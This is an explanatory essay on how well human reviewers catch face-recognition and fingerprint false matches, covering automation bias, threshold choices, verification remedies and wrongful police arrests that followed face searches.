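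Fraud is much rarer among real passport applications than in the test. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one application in 400, and laboratory studies of identity checks suggest that people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

### Better algorithms and longer lists

Face algorithms have improved a lot since 2015, but this hasn't made the reviewer's task easier. Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared how well people did with candidate lists from older algorithms and from newer ones based on deep learning. According to the summary in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), the strangers on the newer lists looked more like the person being searched for. Reviewers using the newer lists found the right person less often when that person was on the list, and picked a stranger more often when that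 person wasn't.

An agency could still find more of the people it is looking for with the newer software. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old algorithm lists the right person in 80% of searches and reviewers recognise 70% of those people, so the agency finds 56%. If a new algorithm lists the right person in 97% of searches and reviewers recognise only 60% of them, the agency finds 58%. But when the person isn't in the database, the new algorithm brings no gain to offset the reviewers' extra mistakes, and each mistake harms a stranger who was wrongly matched.

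Longer lists also cause more errors. Argueta and colleagues also describe a study in which Heyer and colleagues gave lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces to Australian government face examiners. With longer lists, the examiners found fewer of the right people and picked more wrong ones. Quick answers were more accurate than slow ones, perhaps because easy faces take less time.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) report that Italy's police system always returns 50 candidates from a database of more than ten million images. They had 180 untrained people study a face for five seconds and then look for it among 50 others. When the face wasn't there, people made fewer false identifications if the screen showed eight faces at a time than if it showed four or one. This was partly a memory test, so the result may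 not apply to an officer who keeps the search photograph open throughout.

### Examiners and super-recognisers

White and colleagues also tested seven facial examiners, specialists who compare faces in suspected fraud cases and sometimes testify in court. The examiners scored 69.1%, about 20 percentage points above the ordinary officers. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else but were less likely to choose the wrong face, which is the more valuable skill when a mistaken confirmation could lead to an arrest.

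Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (2025) describes this skill as partly inherited, stable over time and hard to teach. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), Towler, Dunn and colleagues gave the passport test to seven super-recognisers, who scored 76%. The examiners scored 69%, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

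Towler and colleagues also compared larger groups on a 2018 professional test for forensic specialists, with 20 difficult pairs of photographs to judge. The scores below measure how reliably each group rated pairs showing the same person as more alike than pairs showing different people. Guessing would score 50%.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| 19 forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 97.4% |
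| 16 examiners, answering alone | 91.0% |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 10 open-source algorithms | 87.6% |
| 106 people without special skill or training | 76.2% |

The examiners needed time to be accurate. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers. In a separate test, examiners did no better than students when they saw each pair for only two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds. An agency that hires examiners but expects an answer within seconds is probably wasting most of their skill.

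The two groups also made different mistakes. Many of the super-recognisers' errors were confident answers that two different people were the same. The examiners made no such errors at the two highest levels of confidence, and they called nearly 10% of pairs inconclusive, while super-recognisers almost never did. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, likewise found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at high confidence, while examiners used the whole scale. The examiners' caution seems better for confirming a match before an arrest, since the police lose at most a lead when the answer is inconclusive.

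Researchers disagree about how far training explains the examiners' results. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) attributes them more to rigorous training and experience than to innate ability. White and colleagues couldn't separate the two, because people who suspected they were good at the job may have been more likely to stay in it. But their results show that a little training followed by years of checking lists isn't enough.

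### Choosing reviewers by test

An employer can test people for this ability before giving them the work. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes how the police in New South Wales, Australia, screened 1,600 employees with three online tests. Only 15, fewer than one in 100, scored far above average on all three. Eleven of them later took the passport test and scored 73.4%, so they still got about one list in four wrong. A looser standard, based on the average of the three tests, produced a group of 38 who scored 65.4% on the passport test.

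Selecting reviewers by test score helped less in *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018), a study of 114 students. Students with high scores in a first session got 77.9% of short candidate lists right a week later, compared with 70.5% for all students. Most of the benefit came from fewer false identifications, with a rate of 13.1% for the high scorers and 20.8% for all students.

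Averaging several people's answers worked better. On the same kind of scale as in the table above, one unselected student scored 87.3%, while the average of three students' ratings scored 94.1%, or 96.3% with selected students. The students answered separately, so one person's mistake could offset another's, but a second reviewer who follows the first would add little.

Balsdon and colleagues also found that the best predictor of performance on candidate lists was performance on other candidate lists. General face tests predicted it less well. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, found something similar in Berlin, where 270 police officers completed three laboratory tests and five tests made from real police images. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory did better as a group on all five police tests. But some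 officers who hadn't qualified also did very well, so a force that relied on laboratory tests would have overlooked them. (Ramon helped to design the police tests and advises the Berlin police.)

### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Reviewers are there to catch the software's mistakes, so the most useful test would use pairs that the software got wrong. Many tests instead use pairs that are hard for people. For *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023), Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues picked 20 pairs that had been too hard for both people and an open-source algorithm from 2019. Untrained people did only modestly better than guessing, while two leading commercial algorithms made no errors. Giving people the final say would have made the results for those pairs worse. But because the commercial algorithms made no errors, the experiment can't show how often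 a person would catch one.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They ran good portraits of about 2,090 people through four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands. A pair in the strictest band, for example, passed the one-in-100,000 threshold but not the one-in-a-million threshold.

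After leaving out twins, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band. They added the three true pairs with the lowest scores that still passed the strictest threshold. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm. The volunteers had no time limit and were not told what the algorithm had decided. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different people".

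| Pairs shown | Share judged "same person" |
|---|---|
| False matches, least strict band | 8.5% |
| False matches, middle band | About 10% |
| False matches, strictest band | 21% |
| True pairs | 67% |

Howard and Sirotin, another member of the team, had helped predict this pattern in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022). When an algorithm fails to match two pictures of one person, the cause may be a mask, an injury or a poor photograph, and a reviewer can often still recognize the person. When it matches two strangers at a strict threshold, they probably do look alike, and the resemblance is likely to fool the reviewer too.

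Edakoth and colleagues' data show that detection fell from about 91% of false matches to 79% at the highest threshold, while the share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled. In their discussion, they overstate the fall, writing that detection "dropped by more than half".

The choice of algorithm also mattered. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. The four were about equal on the usual accuracy tests, so a buyer couldn't have predicted these differences from the test results. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should consider how well people catch an algorithm's errors before choosing it. This seems sensible, but an agency would need many more pairs to compare algorithms this way. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs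 to each band, so a single pair of unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

The experiment used 39 different pairs, six of which were true matches. The averages for those pairs are precise because there were 801 reviewers, but another set of pairs could give rather different averages.

### What a reviewer's "same person" is worth

The ratio m/u, which clerks use to link records, also measures how strongly a reviewer's answer of "same person" supports a match. In the least strict band, a confirmation multiplies the odds that the match is correct by about 8 (0.67/0.085). In the strictest band, it multiplies them by about 3 (0.67/0.21).

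Suppose that half the matches reaching a reviewer are false. A reviewer's confirmation then raises the chance that a match is correct from 50% to about 89% if the false matches come from the least strict band, and to about 76% if they come from the strictest. In the earlier example of a border agency that searches for a million travellers, three in four matches were wrong. Confirmation would raise the share of correct matches there from 25% to about 72% in the first case and about 52% in the second, which would leave nearly half of the confirmed matches wrong.

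Even a ratio of 3 may be too optimistic for that agency, because searching millions of faces requires a false match rate far below one in a million. Edakoth and colleagues had too few portraits to study such strict thresholds, and they expect reviewers to do worse at them.

A reviewer's rejection is also weak evidence. Reviewers failed to recognise a third of the true pairs, so an answer of "different people" reduces the odds that the match is correct by a factor of only about 2.8 in the least strict band and 2.4 in the strictest. An agency that closes a case whenever a reviewer rejects the match will miss some of the people it is looking for. It would do better to get another photograph or ask a specialist.

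These ratios probably understate what reviewers can do with typical pairs, because the researchers chose the false matches with the highest scores in each band and the true matches with the lowest. In other ways, the task was easier than real work. The portraits were sharp, with the subjects facing the camera against a plain background, whereas a still from a shop's camera may be blurred or taken from above. The reviewers also judged one pair at a time and didn't have to search a candidate list.

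The mix of pairs may also have influenced the answers, because nine of every 12 pairs were false, which could have taught people to answer "different". Where nearly all matches are correct, reviewers may get used to saying yes and accept more of the false ones.

### Why a strict threshold still helps

Reviewers do worse at strict thresholds, but a strict threshold removes far more false matches than their weaker performance lets through. An agency that loosened its threshold to give reviewers easier mistakes to catch would therefore end up with more false matches after review.

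Suppose a system compares ten million pairs of strangers. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it reports 10,000 false matches. Of these, 9,000 fall in the least strict band, 900 in the middle band and 90 in the strictest, and ten score higher than any false match in the experiment. Assume reviewers accept 21% of those last ten as well.

| False match rate | False matches sent to reviewers | Wrongly confirmed | Share caught |
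|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 10,000 | About 876 | 91% |
| One in 10,000 | 1,000 | About 111 | 89% |
| One in 100,000 | 100 | About 21 | 79% |

Tightening the threshold from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 cuts wrong confirmations by about 98%, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining false matches. If reviewers accepted all ten of the closest lookalikes, the last row would still show only 29 wrong confirmations. Without a reviewer, the strict threshold would let through 100 false matches, far fewer than the 876 that get past the loose threshold and a reviewer.

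The stricter threshold caused few missed matches in this experiment, since none of the four algorithms missed more than 1% of true pairs at any setting. It could cause many more with poor images, as it did in the iris searches that used only one eye. An agency that works with blurred stills may therefore need a looser threshold and better reviewers.

At the strict threshold, the reviewer prevents 79 errors in ten million comparisons, compared with more than 9,000 at the loose one. Preventing those 79 may still justify the work if each could mean a wrongful arrest. But the reviewer also rejects true matches, up to a third of them if most are as difficult as the ones in the experiment. If the system also reported 1,000 true matches, the reviewer could reject about 330 of them while stopping 79 false ones. This may be acceptable at a passport gate, where a rejection only sends the traveller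 to an officer's desk, but it probably isn't in a search for a missing child, unless someone follows up the rejected matches.

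## How the machine's answer changes the reviewer's judgement

The volunteers who judged those false matches did not know what the algorithm had decided. Reviewers at work usually do, if only because they never receive pairs that the software has rejected. Knowing the machine's answer can lead them to accept it with less scrutiny than the evidence deserves, a tendency called automation bias. The candidate's image can also mislead a reviewer, as it did in one of the best-known fingerprint errors.

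### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched for it in databases of prints from more than 47 million people. A search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that the print belonged to the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager. The examiner then stopped comparing the other candidates, which was normal practice. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

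In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent the unit chief to Madrid to defend the match and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) is the Justice Department Inspector General's report on the error. Daoud's prints weren't in the database, so the search could only return other people whose prints resembled his. Up to ten points, the places where a ridge ends or splits, were arranged in roughly the same way on Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers. The Inspector General knew of no earlier case with more than eight or nine. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated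 complaints recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one involving candidates from a computer search. That count leaves out correct identifications, so it doesn't give an error rate, but it fits NIST's observation that bigger databases produce closer lookalikes.

The examiner then began to read features of Mayfield's print into the one from Madrid. Before the search he had marked seven points. After he saw Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit it better. Daoud's print later showed that he had been right the first time about four of those five. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, he also marked five points that don't exist on Daoud's finger, which brought his total to 15. FBI rules required a supervisor's written approval for any identification with fewer than 12 points, so the imaginary points also removed a check.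 (The supervisor would probably have been the unit chief, who agreed with the match anyway.)

The software had ranked three other people above Mayfield, and the same examiner had searched for at least seven other prints from the Spanish case without identifying anyone. The Inspector General therefore rejected the theory that the examiners trusted the search system too much. Hiding the ranks and scores would probably not have helped Mayfield.

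It is harder to say how much the verification procedure contributed. The second examiner knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. A panel of outside experts said this knowledge had "tainted" the later reviews, and the unit chief admitted that his high regard for both examiners had biased his own, informal review. The unit had made thousands of identifications since he took charge in 2001, and he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier.

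The Inspector General nevertheless found too little evidence that the procedure had caused the error, because the court's expert made the same mistake and had no FBI colleagues to please. This argument seems weak, because the expert, Kenneth Moses, also knew the answer he was checking. He later described when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". But the Spanish examiners presumably knew it too, and they rejected the match.

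Two other FBI examiners had doubts. They looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time to study them properly or had a formal role in the case.

Agents looked into Mayfield's life only because of the match. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, and this made the laboratory less willing to question the match. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical after the Spanish result if Mayfield had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

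### A label next to two faces

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested the effect of the machine's answer directly. Students judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", much like what officers see on screen at automatic passport gates. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the remaining 20%. Thirty students were told to ignore the labels, and another 30 were told to check each pair carefully. Both groups knew that some labels were wrong.

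| Pairs and instruction | Correct answers with right label | With "unresolved" | With wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, ignore labels | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Same person, check pairs | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Different people, ignore labels | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Different people, check pairs | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The bottom row matters most for false matches. With a wrong "same" label, the students' chance of telling two different people apart fell from 69% to 48%, while a correct "different" label barely helped. But each student saw only three wrongly labelled pairs of different people, so the 48% comes from 90 judgements.

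The label also made a student's confirmation weaker evidence of a correct match. Without an answer from the machine, students in the checking group answered "same" for 74% of true pairs and 31% of false ones, so a "same" from them multiplied the odds of a correct match by about 2.4. When the label read "same", they gave that answer for 85% of true pairs and 52% of false ones, which multiplied the odds by only about 1.6. If half the matches sent to these students had been false, about 30% of those they confirmed would have been wrong without the label and 38% with it.

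Another 30 students saw no wrong labels for the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they learned after each answer whether it was correct. Wrong labels appeared in the last 70 pairs. The students' accuracy was then 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one on true pairs, and 39 points lower on false pairs, though the second figure depends on a single wrongly labelled false pair per student. Real reviewers are still more like this group than the other two, because a good algorithm can be right for weeks before it makes a mistake. They may also have less attention to spare, since a passport officer may have to watch up to seven gates at once.

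A decision from another person can have the same effect. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a decision attributed to a computer, some saw one attributed to a person, and others saw none. Both kinds of decision influenced the ratings equally. A second reviewer who knows the first one's conclusion may therefore be no more independent than a reviewer who has seen the software's.

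The same three researchers and a colleague, Barragan, made the task harder in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. They gave random labels to 12 pairs of faces and, for some volunteers, added a digital mask to one face in each pair. Without masks, volunteers wrongly accepted 16% of false pairs labelled "different people" and 21% of those labelled "same person". With masks, the figures were 13% and 33%. The volunteers' average confidence was the same with masks as without, so they don't seem to have noticed how much more they relied on the label. Blurred stills from shop cameras may have a similar effect.

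### Overruling correct answers

Reviewers also overrule the machine when it is right. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) explains that a person and an algorithm do better together than either does alone only if the person corrects the algorithm's errors and defers to it when the person is wrong, but most people don't manage this.

For *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces alone and then another 40 with the answers of a simulated system. Participants were told, truthfully, that the system was right 95% of the time. They averaged 82.2% alone and 91.3% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer. Carragher and Hancock had found the same pattern in five earlier experiments.

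The system made two errors in each set of 40. The published averages imply that people corrected about 1.1 of these but overturned about 2.6 of the 38 correct answers. At those rates, a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 11% of the time. But overall accuracy counts a lost lead and a wrongful arrest as equally bad, so a police force could still reasonably want the reviewer.

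The 130 people who trusted the system gained a median of 10 percentage points from its help, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who didn't. But on the pairs the system got wrong, those who trusted it were right 53% of the time, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Both groups got about 78% of these pairs right without seeing the system's answer. An agency that ranks its reviewers by overall accuracy could therefore favour those who are less likely to catch a false match.

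Trust also grew with use. Of the 30 sceptics, 14 said afterwards that the system had helped them. Fifteen of the 160 people used it well enough to get all 40 pairs right, but they had already been somewhat better than average without help.

### Two seconds to look

People who have less time to look rely on the machine more. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces vanished, people gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

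With two seconds to look, accuracy rose from about 63% to 78% after people saw the system's answer. With ten seconds, it rose from about 68% to 80%. The system's help therefore made up for most of the lost viewing time, though people still did much worse than the system alone. (In an earlier experiment with an easier test, the pattern was similar but could have been due to chance.)

On the pairs the system got wrong, many people gave up a correct answer. The share of correct answers fell by 44% of its starting value when people had two seconds to look, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. This hints that hurried reviewers accept more errors, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each time limit.

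People switched to the system's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Those who had been guessing switched on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. Those who had been certain switched on 6.7% of both, so they resisted most of its bad advice but also ignored most of its good advice.

These results also cast doubt on the common remedy of having reviewers judge the pair before they see the machine's answer. Everyone in the experiment did this, and many still switched to the system's wrong answers. Hua and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped this step, so judging first may still have helped somewhat. The photographs also disappeared, so nobody could take a second look, which probably increased the switching.

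### Which remedies have evidence behind them

An examiner's first reading is more useful if others can see any later changes to it. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) found that FBI examiners now had to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they saw any suspect's print. This rule directly addresses the mistake in Mayfield's case. The only record of the examiner's first reading was the seven points he had entered for the search, and he told investigators that he ignored those when he compared prints. Under the new rule, an examiner can still change his mind, but a colleague can see which points he changed and ask why. Face reviewers could similarly note scars, moles and the shape of the ears in the search image before they open the candidate list.

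The Inspector General also recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion, and the FBI has adopted procedures for it. Howard and colleagues' finding supports this, since a person's decision influenced the volunteers just as much as a computer's did. The second examiner must also receive pairs that the first one rejected or couldn't decide, because otherwise they could guess the first examiner's conclusion from being sent the pair. Blind verification takes more labour, so an agency may want to reserve it for matches that could lead to an arrest. It is also unlikely to catch an error when the resemblance is strong enough to fool two people separately.

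Examiners also need an acceptable way to say that they don't know. At the time of Mayfield's arrest, an FBI examiner who could neither identify nor exclude a suspect usually declared the crime-scene print of "no value", so investigators didn't learn of a possible suspect. The Inspector General worried that in a terrorism case, an examiner afraid of letting a bomber go might lean towards a false identification. An "inconclusive" answer would let investigators look further without treating the person as identified.

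Hiding the machine's answer can help reviewers reject false matches, but it can also make them miss true ones. In Fysh and Bindemann's checking group, students were right about 69% of false pairs when the label read "unresolved", compared with 48% when it wrongly read "same". On true pairs, they were right 74% of the time without the machine's answer and 85% with it. Hiding the answer would therefore suit an agency that worries more about wrongful arrests than about missed matches. With a candidate list, software can also shuffle the faces and leave out their scores. This takes almost no effort and removes an obvious reason to favour the first face, but reviewers will still know that the software rated every face on the list as similar.

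Warning reviewers that the machine makes mistakes sounds more helpful than it proved to be. In a second study with masked faces, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* told some volunteers that the algorithm was 95% accurate and others that it was 65% accurate. Barragan and colleagues concluded that this information reduced the label's influence, and the gaps in their results did shrink:

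| What volunteers knew about accuracy | False pairs accepted with "different people" label | With "same person" label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 33% |
| "95% accurate" | 21% | 32% |
| "65% accurate" | 24% | 29% |

But the gap shrank mainly because volunteers accepted more of the false pairs that the algorithm had supposedly rejected. They accepted almost as many false pairs labelled "same person" as before, and their overall accuracy didn't improve. A reviewer who sees only matches always sees the "same person" label, as in the right-hand column, so the warning would do little good. An honest agency would also have to tell its reviewers that a modern algorithm is far more than 95% accurate on good photographs, which might make them trust it more.

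Other training isn't a reliable solution either. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that studies have generally found little improvement in people's ability to match faces after training.

Planted test cases seem more promising. A supervisor can slip known false matches into the ordinary work and record how many each reviewer confirms. Fysh and Bindemann didn't test this, but their results suggest that it could help. The students who had seen no wrong labels for 140 pairs made more errors on wrongly labelled pairs than the group told to ignore the labels. They also made more than the checking group, but that difference could be due to chance. Regular test cases would ensure that reviewers see errors often enough to keep looking for them.

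The Inspector General couldn't tell whether the FBI's verifiers almost never disagreed with the first examiners because those examiners were careful or because the verifiers weren't really checking. A few test cases with planted errors each year would have shown which it was. The errors have to be realistic, because a reviewer who rejects two faces that look nothing alike might still confirm the kind of lookalike that a search of millions of faces returns.

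### Combining two independent answers

Another approach is to have the person and the algorithm judge separately and then combine their answers. Phillips and colleagues (2018) showed that averaging people's ratings with an algorithm's could make face matching more accurate. Fysh and Bindemann describe an earlier experiment in which combining separate human and algorithm decisions gave nearly perfect results. By contrast, people who saw the algorithm's answer before giving their own usually did worse than the algorithm.

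The ratio m/u helps explain the difference, because the ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose that a match is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone considers the evidence, and that a reviewer who hasn't seen the algorithm's answer is as accurate as the checking group was on unresolved pairs. The reviewer's "same" then has a ratio of about 2.4, and "different" about 0.38 (0.26/0.69). The algorithm's ratios in this table are invented.

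| Algorithm's evidence | Chance of a correct match if reviewer says "same" | If reviewer says "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (ratio of 3) | 88% | 53% |
| Strong (ratio of 1,000) | 99.96% | 99.7% |

When the reviewer has the final say, an answer of "different" rejects the match in both rows, even though the strong match is almost certainly correct. A combined score would keep the strong match and treat the weak one as undecided. This gives the reviewer's opinion the most influence when the algorithm is unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

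The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer judges without knowing the algorithm's answer. Otherwise, the reviewer's answer of "same" partly repeats the algorithm's answer, and the combined score counts the same evidence twice. For the same reason, an agency should combine the algorithm's score with the reviewer's first answer, not a later revision.

Combining scores could leave nobody responsible for the decision, but an agency can keep a person in charge. For example, it could act on a match only if a reviewer who hasn't seen the algorithm's answer reaches the same one, and send disagreements to a specialist who doesn't know which answer came from the algorithm. This would still lose some true matches, but fewer than if one ordinary reviewer could reject matches alone.

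The main weakness of combining people's answers with an algorithm's is that both tend to be wrong on the same pairs, as Carragher and Hancock found. The answers therefore aren't independent, and the combined score overstates the certainty of the result. Barragan and colleagues suspect that the gains in Phillips's study came mostly from people recognising true pairs that the algorithm had missed. If so, the study provides little evidence of how well the method catches false matches, the errors that lead to wrongful arrests.

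Barragan and colleagues suggest that for some uses, reviewers should concentrate on information other than the face. The same applies to fingerprints. Four experienced examiners wrongly agreed that a print was Mayfield's, while the FBI's investigation, which included 24-hour surveillance, found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings.

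## Police searches for an unknown suspect's face

Police forces have arrested innocent people on face matches, much as the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield on a fingerprint match. In the known cases, somebody usually looked at the match before the arrest, but officers then failed to look for other evidence, or found evidence in the suspect's favour and made the arrest anyway.

### What should happen before an arrest

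*Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy that the New York City Police Department revised in February, sets out a fairly thorough procedure. A detective who has pictures of an unknown burglar sends them, with a case number, to one of the department's facial recognition investigators. The investigator confirms that the request falls under one of six permitted uses, such as identifying a suspect, a witness or a dead person, and chooses the best picture. If none is good enough, the detective can send more. The investigator may crop, rotate or brighten the picture but may not alter the face.

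Software compares the suspect's picture with arrest and parole photographs and returns a list of candidates. A facial recognition investigator then compares each candidate with the picture by eye, checking features such as the ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. If one seems to match, other investigators review the choice, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The detective then receives a report with the picture used for the search and a warning that the match doesn't establish probable cause, the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest. The detective must find corroborating evidence before arresting anyone.

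The policy is unclear about when the detective learns a candidate's name. One passage has several people review the candidate before the detective is told, but another has the detective run a background check before the other investigators have reviewed the match. The policy also doesn't require those investigators to judge the faces without knowing their colleague's choice, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Its most serious gap is probably that it doesn't define corroborating evidence.

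The NYPD's statement that it has never arrested anyone solely on facial recognition results may be literally true and still offer little protection. In April 2025 the department arrested Trevis Williams for exposing himself to a woman. According to Jones's *The Face of Criminality* (2026), he was eight inches taller than the culprit and had been 12 miles away. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lists his arrest in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit it brought for a Florida man, Robert Dillon. The ACLU alleges that in every case it lists, police followed the search with a photo line-up or some other visual identification. An officer can therefore say that the arrest didn't rest on the search alone.

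### Robert Williams and the photo line-up

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft from a boutique. Software had wrongly linked him to the shop's security footage, and police had then held a photo line-up. They detained him for about 30 hours. When officers showed him stills from the footage, he held them up to his face, and one officer replied, "The computer must have gotten it wrong." According to Jones, the only thing Williams and the man in the stills had in common was that both were large Black men.

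Detroit's check failed because police counted a photo line-up as new evidence corroborating the match. In a photo line-up, the witness sees the suspect's picture among those of several "fillers", people who look like the suspect but whom police know to be innocent. This works reasonably well if police found the suspect through a tip or a fingerprint, because an innocent suspect then has no particular reason to look like the offender. A face search, however, picks people because they look like the offender. The ACLU points out that an innocent person picked this way will nearly always look more like the offender than the fillers do, so a witness trying to help will tend to choose that person.

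The ratio m/u shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that a witness picks the offender from a line-up of six 60% of the time when he is in it, and picks somebody half the time when he isn't. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the five fillers do, the witness will pick him one time in 12. If he is the best lookalike from millions of photographs, the witness might pick him 40% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

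| How police found the suspect | Witness picks him if guilty | Witness picks him if innocent | Ratio | Chance of guilt after a pick, if 50% before | If 4% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tip or other evidence | 60% | 8% | 7.2 | 88% | 23% |
| A face search | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 6% |

The last column starts from an estimate by Detroit's police chief, cited by Jones, that the city's system misidentified suspects in 96% of cases. If only 4% of matches are correct, even a good line-up wouldn't justify an arrest.

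Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, also says in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* that victims who see a picture of someone very like the offender are highly likely to identify that person. By the ACLU's count, this happened in more than half of the known wrongful arrests in the US. In two others, in New Jersey and Maryland, an officer made the identification, which has the same flaw.

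A fairer line-up would use fillers who resemble the offender as closely as the suspect does, perhaps other people from the candidate list whom police have already ruled out. But evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's face, such as a phone record or a fingerprint, would be far better. Detroit police could also have compared the still with Williams's face before arresting him.

### Two arrests in Jacksonville

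In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to the lawsuit described in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), an officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a search with the photographs, which returned Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, as a 93% match. That figure was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a line-up, but the ACLU alleges that the employee hadn't seen the crime.

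WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) explains that police already had good reasons for doubt. An employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours from the McDonald's, and few people are regulars that far from home. A search of plate-reader records found no sign of Dillon's car near the restaurant around that time, though this proves little, since he could have come in another car. Dillon also told an officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose.

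The man had also picked up an order placed in advance, and the ACLU alleges that police never asked McDonald's for the account or payment records. It says the officer omitted the evidence in Dillon's favour from his arrest warrant application, so the judge would not have been able to consider it. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work that day.

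Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges against him. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the sheriff's office linked him to the sale of a stolen car through an 85% facial recognition match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. The only other known step investigators took was to show a line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. A second witness adds little here, because the same strong resemblance can fool both. The sheriff's office replied that it was incorrect to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor.

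### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In the spring of 2025, a woman used stolen identities to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. According to a lawsuit by Angela Lipps, as described in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, police in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the photograph on a fake ID, and the facial-recognition software returned a social media picture of Lipps. She lived in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, and says she had never been to North Dakota.

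West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo's detectives. In WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, says the detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photographs and that the ID was the one used in their own case.

Nobody checked whether the photograph showed the woman who had gone into the banks. A fraudster can put anybody's picture on a fake ID, so even a perfect match would have identified only the person in the picture. Somebody needed to compare Lipps with the woman in the bank footage, and Lipps's lawsuit alleges that they differed in face, build and tattoos. New York's report would probably have exposed the misunderstanding, because it includes the picture used for the search.

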